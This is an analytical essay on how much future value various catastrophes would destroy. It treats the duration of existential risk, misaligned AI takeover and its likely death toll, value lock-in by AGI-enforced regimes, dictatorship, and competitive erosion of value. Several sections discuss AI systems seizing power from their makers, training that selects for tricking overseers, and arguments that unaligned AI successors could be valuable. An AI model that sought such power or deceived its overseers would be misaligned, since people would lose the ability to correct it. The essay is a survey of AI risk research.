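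The third reason he examines is the settlement of other planets. It would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligent AI or someone determined to spread a pathogen. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but that safety is many thousands of years away.

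Advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every other risk, an argument Thorstad sets aside as too large for his paper. According to Forethought's essay, superintelligent systems could predict and manage most environmental threats, and new technology would stop producing new dangers once civilisation had invented nearly everything it ever would. MacAskill offers these as reasons why a government or a set of values might last indefinitely, but most of them apply equally to a species. For someone who expects such AI within decades, this argument is a better reason to expect a short time of perils than the three that Thorstad rejects. But it relies on AI to end extinction risk, when many pessimists consider AI the largest source of that risk, and the power that ended the danger could also be a permanent dictatorship.

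The assumption of constant risk also needs a defence. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible with an extinction risk of 20%, or even 1%, per century. If the risk is now as high as pessimists think, it has risen enormously in a very short time. This doesn't show whether it will rise or fall next, but it makes today's level hard to treat as a guide to the next million years.

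Preventing extinction can be extremely valuable even if the time of perils is improbable. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has replied to Thorstad along these lines, arguing that only someone very confident that the danger will not pass can conclude that the expected value is low. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% forever, but sees a 1% chance that it will stay there for two centuries and then fall to 0.01%. A 10% cut gains 0.1v in the first case and 160v in the second, so its expected gain is about 1.7v, or about 17 times the gain under the constant-risk model. With a 10% chance of the safer future, the expected gain is about 16v.

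Thorstad could answer that the chance of such a low risk should be very small, and that remote chances of huge gains should not decide what people do. The second answer is persuasive for chances of one in a billion, but much less so for chances of 1% or 10%, which people take seriously when they insure a house or board a ship. His models do show that a high estimate of today's risk is not enough to make the case for preventing extinction, which also requires a reason to think there is a real chance that the risk will fall almost to zero.

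## Takeover by misaligned AI

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over the future. Unlike a pandemic that killed everyone, a takeover would leave intelligent agents in control of the Earth, and they would probably also use the resources of other stars. The size of the loss depends on what they would do with the Earth and those resources.

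AI researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", a single probability that AI leads to disaster. The answer may refer to any of three quantities: the chance that misaligned AI systems take over, the chance that humans die if that happens, and the fraction of achievable value that a takeover would destroy. Expected loss is the first multiplied by the third. Deaths aren't part of that formula, although they are what most people imagine. Someone can consistently think that a takeover is unlikely, that most people would survive it, and that it would still destroy nearly all of the future's achievable value.

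The formula for extinction with a possible successor, severity = 1 − p × w, also applies here. AI systems would almost certainly replace humanity as the dominant power, so p, the probability of a successor, is close to 1. The severity is therefore roughly 1 − w, where w is the value of the AI systems' future as a fraction of the value of humanity's. A takeover is as bad for the long run as extinction with no successor if w is 0, and destroys no long-run value if w is 1, however terrible it is for the people alive at the time.

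### Whether people would survive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AI systems took over. He assumes the systems seize effectively all power rather than gaining it through deals with humans that they honor. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

If the AI systems had no reason at all to keep humans alive, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industry. Factories expanding at full speed might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. But sparing people would mainly delay the expansion, probably by less than a month, and the AI systems would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth as well would mean losing more, though probably still under a billionth. A very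 slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough for them to spare people.

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight preference for keeping people alive at about 85%. This preference might come from training, or from trade with others who care about humans, such as aliens the AI systems expect to meet. He gives around a 20% chance that a slight preference would fail to save people. The AI systems might be too impatient to delay industrial expansion by a month, or too worried about falling behind one another in an industrial race. They might also never act on the preference, since human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond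 recognition, and 5% for extinction during the takeover itself, when killing people might make success more likely.

That makes the chance of extinction roughly 25%, given a takeover. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

These results depend heavily on the 85% chance that AI systems would care even a little. A reader who replied to the notes could not put that chance above 10 to 15%. On that reader's estimate, if AI systems that don't care kill everyone, as Greenblatt assumes, the chance of extinction rises from 25% to at least 85%.

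The same reader gave an example to explain why a slight preference could save people's lives without giving them a share of the universe. Suppose an AI system counts each human death as −1, a star used as humans would like as +10, and a star used as it would like as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would lower its total by 8 billion, the value of eight million stars used as it would like, so it leaves the solar system alone. But giving humans any further star would lower its total by 990 and save nobody, so it gives them none, and humanity ends up with one of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster.

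*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that something like this is the likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course. Factory-farmed animals suffer because humans want something from them. Superintelligent AI would want nothing from humans, so it would lack that reason to treat them badly, and their lives could be as good as its technology could make them within the resources it allowed them. The argument requires only that AI systems care about humans roughly as much as humans would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could protect using a trivial amount of resources. But the limit on resources would still prevent people from ever growing into minds as powerful as the AI systems in charge, and in the very distant future their small share would run out sooner than a larger one would.

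One reader objected that this balance is fragile, because AI systems that cared slightly less would let humanity die out and ones that cared slightly more would share real power. Another cited an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that superintelligent AI would probably be fatal. In his analogy, the sunlight the Earth needs is a tiny part of the Sun's output, like a few dollars of a billionaire's fortune, and billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who asks. This is a fair warning against inferring generosity from wealth, but people do spend some of their resources on saving endangered species, and a similar fraction of an AI civilisation's resources would be plenty to keep humanity alive.

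On a linear view, whether people survive hardly changes the severity of a takeover, because their share of the resources would be so small. In 2023, Greenblatt wrote that extinction would not be much worse than a full takeover that people survived. On a bounded view, survival could matter a great deal. In an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill scored common-sense utopia at 0.8 on such views. If the AI systems left humanity with such a utopia, and what they did elsewhere had no moral weight, the severity would be only 0.2.

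### The fragility of human values

In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a scenario in which, ten thousand years from now, AI systems have enclosed every star within ten thousand light years of Earth to harvest its energy. Nobody in this scenario is happy about it, and there may be nothing conscious there.

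Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" explains why he expects such a complete loss. Human values have many parts, including happiness, friendship, curiosity, freedom, and contact with the real world. We rarely notice most of them because everyone we deal with shares them. An AI system that acquired nearly all of these values but not our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the stars burned out. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

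The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the parts of value multiply rather than add. If a future's value is the average of its scores, from 0 to 1, on ten parts, then a future that scores 0 on one part and 1 on the rest is still worth 0.9. If its value is the product of those scores, the same future is worth 0, and one that scores 0.5 on every part is worth about 0.001. The second assumption is that a powerful AI system will drive whatever it doesn't value down to zero. Even a system that isn't hostile to friendship would have reason to eliminate it if friendship used energy that could otherwise serve the system's goal and added nothing to that goal.

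Neither assumption is certain. People seem to reason multiplicatively about some losses. Most would see little worth in a universe of brilliant art with no one conscious to enjoy it. For other losses, additive reasoning is more natural. A happy and free society with no interest in science might seem to lack something but still have worth. Several AI systems with different goals might also together preserve more of what humans value than any one of them would.

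Barnett disputes the idea that an AI system's goals would be practically random, because developers train these systems on enormous amounts of human writing, from which they will learn human concepts of what is good. But a system can understand a value without sharing it, as a fraudster understands honesty. A takeover would also be evidence that training had failed to give the system the intended goals, though perhaps not that all its goals were worthless.

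The most serious problem for this argument is that it also applies to humans. If a small error in values destroys nearly all the value of the future, a civilisation run by humans with slightly mistaken values would lose nearly as much. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best feasible future), the future would be worth 0.05 under human control for this reason and 0.001 under misaligned AI. Takeover would then destroy 98% of the value humanity could have expected, but only 4.9% of the value of the best feasible future. People who appeal to fragility to show that takeover is uniquely terrible therefore need a reason to expect humans to do much better. Greenblatt thinks that thoughtful people who reflected for long enough would agree with each other about what is good far more than AI systems would agree with them.

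### Could unaligned AI create as much value?

Matthew Barnett thinks most people who worry about AI takeover exaggerate how bad it would be. He listed his disagreements in a December 2023 forum discussion, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett 2023). He has also argued at more length that a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, has little reason to prefer a human future to an unaligned AI one.

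Total utilitarians value well-being equally, whichever species has it. Even an AI system that wants nothing but paperclips could be conscious and take satisfaction in making them. Barnett doubts that this satisfaction is less important than what people get from a luxury watch. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although the last ancestor they shared with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Many theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that advanced AI could share.

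Barnett also gives reasons to expect less from a future under human control. Few people are total utilitarians, and if humans kept control of AI, he expects them to spend most of the new wealth on themselves and their families. Many would also want to leave wild places alone, even if machines built there could run huge numbers of happy minds. AI systems trained on human writing might pick up our moral ideas without our attachment to wilderness, and so might do better by utilitarian standards than we would. Barnett concludes that, from a total utilitarian perspective, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and plausibly close to zero. He still thinks alignment is clearly good for the people alive now, whose interests he gives a lot of weight.

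Greenblatt replied that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. Minds that happen to be conscious while producing or enjoying goods exist because of economic demand, and nobody has designed their lives to be as good as possible. Agents who set out to create valuable lives could get far more value from each unit of computing power, so he expects nearly all the value in any future to come from them. Selfishness among humans and among AI systems then roughly cancels out, and the important comparison is between the altruists on each side.

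He also thinks a minority of altruists could have a large effect. Suppose 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to use vast amounts of computing power to do good, and the other 90% mainly compete for status. The status-seekers might bid for land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving computing power in distant galaxies cheap enough for the altruists to buy most of it. Under AI control, the same trade would require AI systems that want roughly what those altruists want. Greenblatt suspects that even two agents trying to create good experiences could disagree so much about which are best that each would see the other's efforts as less than a hundredth as valuable as its own.

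Barnett answered that an AI system's happiness is worth no less because the system pursued it selfishly. This is right on a utilitarian view, which judges a happy life by its happiness. But Greenblatt's reply was about how much happiness there would be. Ten billion selfish humans have no reason to fill galaxies with other happy minds, and selfish AI systems would not necessarily have one either. If an AI system wanted happiness for itself and could copy itself without limit, the amount might still be enormous. Greenblatt thinks current training methods are more likely to produce systems that care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences, but there is little evidence about this.

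The argument is strongest on a linear view of value, where the use of distant galaxies matters most. Someone who thinks a modest civilisation achieves most of the available value has less reason to look for altruists with ambitions on a cosmic scale, and more reason to ask whether the AI systems would be conscious and content.

The two also disagreed about whether AI control would be worse than alien control. Greenblatt would expect 50 to 90% of the value of human control if aliens ran the universe, but only 10 to 30% if AI systems took it over. Barnett found this bizarre, because AI systems learn from human data and aliens would not. Greenblatt replied that AI systems that take over are an unusual group. He imagined a system that had spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text. Its developers then selected it for results, which partly meant selecting it for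 tricking its overseers. Barnett pointed out that evolution also selects for deception, and that humans constantly lie to each other.

### When an AI would be a good successor

Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's language model alignment team, discussed the same problem in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* According to *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, he separates two easily confused ideas: that an AI system is a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer and its treatment matters, and that it has preferences we would be glad to see shape the universe. We could owe an AI system decent treatment and still have good reason not to give it control of the future.

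Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose, as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing its own strange version of maximising profit. He says this could be valuable, but that its value is certainly not obvious.

His example of a more promising successor is a civilisation that developed inside a computer simulation. It would have come to its values in roughly the way we did, and the golden rule gives us some reason to treat it as we would like to be treated in its place. Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to aliens, and even to dogs that humans had carefully made as intelligent as people. Both are in something like our position, so he would not much mind swapping places with them. He feels less of this goodwill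 towards AI systems that seized power.

Even if humans knew how to build a good unaligned successor, Christiano would prefer aligned AI because humans could still decide to hand over control later, whereas they could not decide to take it back once they had lost it.

A deliberate handover therefore differs greatly from a takeover, although AI systems end up in charge in both. Forethought argues that handing over to AI systems that pursue the good need only be better than the alternative, and that the default human future is probably far from the best. It suggests a compromise in which present-day values govern the region around the Earth, while AI systems use distant space to create as much value as possible. Such proposals support a high w for AI systems that people have chosen with care, but do little to raise it for systems that took over against their makers' wishes.

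### What people have estimated

These are all guesses, and several of their authors say so. The table gives the exact quantity that each one measures.

| Estimate by | Date | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | August 2019 | Fall in the expected value of the future from failing to align AI, allowing for the chance of success | 10% |
| Christiano | December 2021 | The same | 10% or 20% |
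| Christiano | December 2021 | Fall in value if alignment fails as badly as it can | close to 100% |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | 2022 | Chance of an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Chance of AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Chance that a takeover happens and kills most people within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Greenblatt | December 2023 | Chance of AI takeover | about 25% |
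| Greenblatt | December 2023 | Value of the future after a takeover, relative to human control | 10–30% |
| Barnett | December 2023 | Value of unaligned AI built now, relative to aligned AI built now | 15% |
| Greenblatt | September 2025 | Chance of human extinction, given a takeover | about 25% |
| Greenblatt | September 2025 | Expected share of people killed, given a takeover | about 50% |

Christiano's 2019 figure, a 10% loss of the future's expected value, comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, in which he says he made the number up. The figure covers only cases where people try to build an AI system that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. He added that there cannot be many problems this large, and used the figure to work out what one person's career might achieve. If good preparation could halve the loss, and one more researcher could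 contribute a thousandth of that reduction, the researcher would save one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value.

Christiano's 2021 figures come from an interview with Daniel Filan, who asked whether the 10% or 20% assumed that alignment had failed. Christiano said it did not. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he would expect to lose nearly everything, though the result would probably be a little better than a barren Earth. In 2019 he sounded more hopeful, and listed as a last line of defence the possibility that unaligned AI is "probably not that bad". The two remarks are compatible, because alignment can fail in many ways that are less severe than the worst case he described in 2021.

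*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks his 2023 figure of 22% into a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that even smarter systems, built by those systems, do so later. Dividing his 2021 loss of 10% or 20% by 22% gives a severity of about 0.45 or 0.9. These values are only suggestive, because he gave the numbers more than a year apart and AI could be misaligned without taking over.

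The Samotsvety forecast, as Future Matters reported it, covers only takeovers that would be existential catastrophes. Multiplying it by an average severity for all takeovers would therefore adjust for the milder ones twice. Greenblatt's 25% is for any autonomous AI coup or revolution, such as one that breaks the law or subverts the normal ways in which power changes hands. It would not include a gradual, lawful loss of human influence.

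Barnett's 15% is one of four estimates that he said he had not thought about much. He valued aligned AI built tomorrow at 100%, aligned AI built in a hundred years at 50%, unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15% and unaligned AI built in a hundred years at 25%. A century's delay halves the value of aligned AI because he cares especially about people who exist now and about present communities and values. If waiting guaranteed alignment, building AI now would still be better on these numbers unless the chance of misalignment were above about 59%, since 0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 15 is roughly 50. In Bostrom's calculation, a century's delay loses almost no value, so waiting would be better even if the chance of misalignment were tiny.

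By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt thought he and Barnett might have only minor quantitative disagreements about the value lost. The 15% estimate is close to the middle of his range, but this is weak evidence that either is right. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one working day on the question, and that all the people whose judgement he would trust had probably spent less than three full-time years combined on it.

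### From a conditional loss to an expected loss

Greenblatt's two figures from December 2023 are enough for a worked example. Take 20%, the middle of his range, as the value left after a takeover. The takeover then destroys 80% of the value the future would have had under human control. With a 25% chance of takeover, the expected loss is

0.25 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.20

or a fifth of the value of a human-controlled future. If w is 10% instead, the expected loss is 22.5%, and if w is 30%, it is 17.5%.

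Christiano's 10% is an unconditional estimate, so it already includes the chance of avoiding the problem. Treating it as the damage a takeover would do and multiplying it by a 25% chance of takeover counts that chance twice. The resulting expected loss is 2.5%, an eighth of the result above.

The 0.20 is a fraction of the value humans would have achieved. If human control would lead to a future worth 0.4, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, a takeover would reduce this to 0.08. The expected value of the future is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.08, or 0.32, so the possibility of takeover lowers it by 0.08. If human control would lead to a future worth only 0.1, perhaps because it would end in a dictatorship or a serious moral mistake, the same calculation gives a reduction of 0.02.

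The loss from a takeover should be measured against the value human control would have had in the worlds where a takeover happens. In those worlds, companies and governments may have been careless or unable to cooperate, and they might also have used the future poorly if they had kept control of it. Suppose human control would be worth 0.4 on average but only 0.2 in those worlds, while the AI systems' future is still worth 0.08. With a 25% chance of takeover, the expected loss falls from 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.08) = 0.08 to 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.08) = 0.03.

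## Permanent entrenchment of power and values

Humanity could keep AI systems under control and still lose most of the future's value if the people who command those systems use them to stay in power forever. The loss depends first on how long their rule lasts. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years and a dictatorship makes the first thousand of them worthless. If things then go as well as they would have otherwise, the dictatorship has destroyed a millionth of the future's value, whereas one that never ended would destroy all of it. An unjust law or a false moral belief likewise does little long-run damage if a later generation drops it.

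It would be very hard for a regime to last a billion years. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in any century survives for only 10,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its chance of falling would have to be about seven in 100 million per century, and no government in history has come close to that level of stability.

In the past, power and values changed partly because rulers died and their successors wanted different things. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Rulers could leave laws behind, but other people had to interpret them. Rebellions, famines, new technologies, blunders and foreign armies also brought change. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's essay for Forethought, argues that advanced technology could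 remove nearly all these causes of change. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work people can, will arrive within our lifetimes and compress a great deal of technological progress into years or decades.

### Rulers who do not die

A mind running on a computer does not age, and anyone who has the file can copy it. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Forethought's essay concludes that such a regime could persist indefinitely without outside interference. It is safe to claim that digital minds could be copied exactly, since computers already copy files exactly, but the claim that a human mind could be uploaded is far more speculative. The scenario also relies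 on a guess that the copies would stay loyal to each other. Each would presumably want supreme power for himself, as Stalin did, so Stalin might have been safer with AI systems trained to obey him than with ones that resembled him.

A ruler who lives for a million years could still change his mind, unless he has the technology to make his beliefs and preferences permanent. A religious zealot might choose to be certain of his faith regardless of the evidence, and a party loyalist might make his loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Some changes would be self-sustaining, because someone who makes himself want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, has no reason to undo the change.

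Rulers could also design the people they rule. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then ensure that his subjects sincerely adore him, and he would not need secret police. The same ability could also fix the values of a society that has no dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once a generation can pass on its own values exactly. Well-meaning parents and companies could cause this without intending to, just by avoiding values they consider bad.

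### AI systems that enforce a fixed goal

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how AI could preserve a set of goals more reliably than laws or loyal officials. In the version in Forethought's essay, a country, company or alliance that militarily dominates the world takes four steps to make a constitution last forever.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
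2. It gives this AGI the means to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and by stopping anyone from building robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It restarts the original AGI from time to time, to check that the AI systems now in charge, which go on learning, still have the goals they started with.

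MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

Storage and checking rely on ordinary properties of digital files, because comparing several copies reveals damage to any one of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Training the AGI is a much bigger technical assumption, since developers cannot yet reliably give a powerful AI system exactly the goal they choose. Rulers who tried to do so without a reliable method would risk losing power to the system. A restarted original would also give consistent but not necessarily sensible answers about situations its makers never imagined, which could make the regime worse without shortening it.

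MacAskill speculates that a dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn even a small lead into an overwhelming one. He also expects such a power to entrench itself, because power helps with almost any goal and a liberal government that declined to lock in its values would leave room for fascists to take over later. As evidence, he cites rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, including Pol Pot and Pope Innocent III, whose crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France.

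These cases are good evidence that rulers want to keep power, but weaker evidence that they would let a machine enforce it. A constitution that an AI enforces against everyone also binds the ruler who wrote it, and autocrats have usually preferred to remain free to change course. They could avoid being bound by writing a constitution that tells the AI to obey them, but then the rules it enforces could change whenever they changed their minds.

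Several powers could also use the method together. Two countries might sign a treaty and build their military and police AI systems to enforce it. Each would have to inspect the other's systems, which would require far better ways of reading a neural network's goals than anyone has today. Both would avoid the losses that conflict brings, so MacAskill thinks some such treaties would be desirable, though not necessarily permanent ones.

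### Outside rivals and first claims on space

Foreign rivals have ended many regimes that faced little opposition at home, but a world government would have no such rivals. Separate powers could also survive indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, which scholars of international relations call defence-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers invented ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage once civilisation had made nearly every possible invention, attackers could not expect a new invention to overcome it.

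The distances between stars might make star systems easier to defend than to attack. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, an attacker would have to hit precise targets from light years away, while defenders could shelter behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wants. If defence is easier, whoever first claims a star system can keep it for as long as they like. A rule of "finders keepers" would give the stars to whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would give them to the richest. A more principled procedure might rest on mistaken principles. Owners could later trade stars or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one, so the future could be locked in even if nobody wanted that.

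Forethought's essay suggests that permanent entrenchment could come soon after AGI. Sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. But one minute of that output is more energy than the world now uses in 30 million years, so somebody would first have to build an enormous industry in space. The view that defending a star system would be easier than attacking it is also a guess about engineering, because nobody has built the weapons or the defences. Another guess, about politics, is that powerful groups would respect early claims to star systems until the claimants could defend them.

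### Whether the effects would wash out

Many people who care about the long run doubt that anything short of extinction can predictably affect it. Empires and religions that once seemed eternal have changed or vanished, and the effects of any one event should fade over millions of years. Extinction seems to be the exception because it is irreversible.

MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not imply endless upheaval. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. The analogy shows only that change can stop. The reasons to think it will stop are AGI-enforced institutions and secure claims on space, so his reply is no stronger than the case that those mechanisms would work.

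Someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects has no long-run reason to prevent a misaligned AI takeover, because on this view nobody could predict whether the AI systems' civilisation would be better or worse than ours. Anyone who expects it to be worse accepts that an event this century can predictably change the quality of the whole future.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. On this definition, a locked-in society can keep changing, and its rulers may be free to reform it as long as they almost certainly won't. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which has three conditions: the event could easily have gone otherwise, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's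 lifetime, and they change how good we should expect the future to be. The third is often the hardest to meet. If either the United States or China became dominant for good, the effects might be permanent, but people would still have to judge which would lead to a better world in a million years.

A regime could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have only about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, which would take 27 successes in a row. If its chance of failure instead halved at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Gaining control of AGI during the first few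 stages could reduce the chance of failure in this way. MacAskill thinks even the American founders might turn out to have achieved lock-in escape velocity, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the founders' liberal ideas.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power ruling the Earth would still meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its unchallenged rule would not last forever. But a better human civilisation would meet the same aliens, so their arrival would shorten the future in both cases and need not change the fraction of its value that the regime destroys.

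MacAskill guesses that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, so this is a guess about how much will be settled, for better or worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, though neither this estimate nor MacAskill's comes from a model.

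### A single permanent dictator

The value of the future under a permanent dictatorship could vary enormously, depending on what the dictator wanted. A dictator who wanted the best possible world, and would change the system of government to get it, might lose almost none of the achievable value. One who wanted the worst possible world would create a future worse than extinction. If that future were worth −0.5, the severity would be 1.5, meaning that the loss would exceed the entire achievable value.

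Most dictators would want something in between. One person's comforts would use up very little of a galaxy, so some people hope that even a weak wish to do good might decide what a dictator did with the rest. However, *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that some selfish desires have no natural limit, and a dictator might want to own as many star systems as possible. He might also sincerely want to do good but be mistaken about what is good, and fill the universe with temples to his god.

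Reflection could correct such a mistake only if the dictator were willing to reflect. He might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to learn because he suspected it would change him. Moral progress often depends on having to justify yourself to people who disagree, and nobody could make a dictator do that.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is a more hopeful essay about control over artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that most people are basically good in good circumstances, and that the best circumstance is absolute security with a loyal superintelligent AI that supplies the truth on request. Rulers in that position would probably refine their beliefs and become better people, according to the essay, which puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1–10%.

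Fear of rivals may well explain some of what dictators do, such as Stalin's murder of around a million people between 1936 and 1938. But a ruler who faces no danger or criticism also has little reason to question himself. And even if most people are basically good, MacAskill expects those who seize power to be more prone than average to sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

An average over possible dictators can depend heavily on how bad the future would be under a rare cruel one. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance of a well-meaning dictator whose future is worth 0.8, a 75% chance of an indifferent one whose future is worth 0.02, and a 5% chance of a cruel one whose future is worth −1. The expected value is 0.16 + 0.015 − 0.05 = 0.125, so the severity is 0.875. If the cruel future is worth −10 instead, the expected value falls to −0.325 and the severity rises to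 about 1.3.

### Rule by a few people or by misaligned AI

If dictators could be that bad, misaligned AI might be the lesser evil. Davidson (2025) leans towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. His first argument is that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI models only for good behaviour. He judged the models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

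However, only some people and some AI systems would seize power, so those are the ones to compare, rather than the average person and the average AI system. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make their systems accept human control. Davidson thinks it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give those systems good values, since a system could seize power in order to do something decent with it. Humans who seize power are probably more self-obsessed and ruthless than most people. They might behave better once nobody could threaten them, but they might also torture enemies for revenge or pleasure, which an AI system with strange goals would have no motive to do.

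Davidson concedes that future AI systems may be less kind than the ones he had in mind. Developers may train them mostly on automated tasks such as programming, where the reward depends only on results. Such a system might care about finishing tasks efficiently and use large parts of the future for things of no value to people.

Readers made a stronger version of this objection in the LessWrong discussion *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Networks that learn from rewards often acquire goals their trainers did not intend, such as identifying measuring rulers instead of tumours, and the unintended goals of more complex systems might make no sense to humans. The readers also argued that AI systems would be more likely than a human dictator to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants that, and that things might improve as long as people survive under a dictator.

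Another reader answered that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation. If Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with AI companions he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. Also, the hope of later improvement favors human rule only if that rule can end. If a dictator made his power permanent, the survivors would have no more chance of change than people living under a misaligned AI.

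Small differences in the worst cases can reverse the ranking. Suppose a misaligned AI's future would be worth 0.08, slightly less than the 0.125 for the mixture of dictators. If the cruel dictator's future is worth −2 instead of −1, the mixture's value falls to 0.075, slightly less than the AI's future. Nobody has good evidence about how likely such cruelty is or how far it would go, so Davidson's tentative preference is hard to confirm or refute.

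One reader suggested that people deciding whether to work on alignment compare the worlds where alignment barely succeeds with those where it barely fails. AI systems that only just escaped human control might have kept some human values, so the future under them could be better than after the average AI takeover.

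## Slow erosion of value through competition

Even without a permanent dictator, the future could gradually lose its value if no one is in charge and rival groups compete forever. Groups that spend only on growth and defence grow faster than groups that also spend on music, leisure or care for the old. Given enough time, the groups that spent least on anything else own nearly all resources, and they may not value the things that made the future worth having. This can happen without a war or coup, and every step can look like progress.

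Competition has not eroded value so far, or at least not fully, because many of the things people value have also helped them compete. Healthy, educated and fairly free people make good workers and soldiers. Those who worry about value erosion argue that this overlap was a lucky result of past conditions, and that new technology could end it.

### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" describes two futures in which evolution makes things worse, to counter the belief that evolution leads to better things because it led to us. In both futures, minds run on computers and can copy themselves, so selection works much faster than it does on animals.

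In one possible future, these minds buy software modules for particular mental tasks. A mind gets more work done by replacing its own arithmetic with a bought module, then its planning, negotiation and eventually judgement. Modules in a standard format also work together more efficiently than the idiosyncratic parts of a human mind. If consciousness depends on a kind of organisation that the modules lack, these replacements eventually eliminate it, even though every purchase made business sense. The result is a highly complex economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it. On views that tie value to conscious experience, this outcome has a severity of 1, the same as extinction with no successor.

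In the other future, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Humour, dancing, sport and long conversations take time and energy, and evolution may have kept them partly because they signal qualities that are hard to fake. If employers could inspect minds directly, they would not need these signals, and the most competitive way of life might be endless repetitive work.

Bostrom offers both as possibilities, not forecasts. The first depends on an open question about consciousness. Someone who shares Barnett's view that many kinds of information processing are conscious would expect the modules to have experiences too. The second is easier to believe, but it is less clear how bad it would be, because an efficient worker might also love the work.

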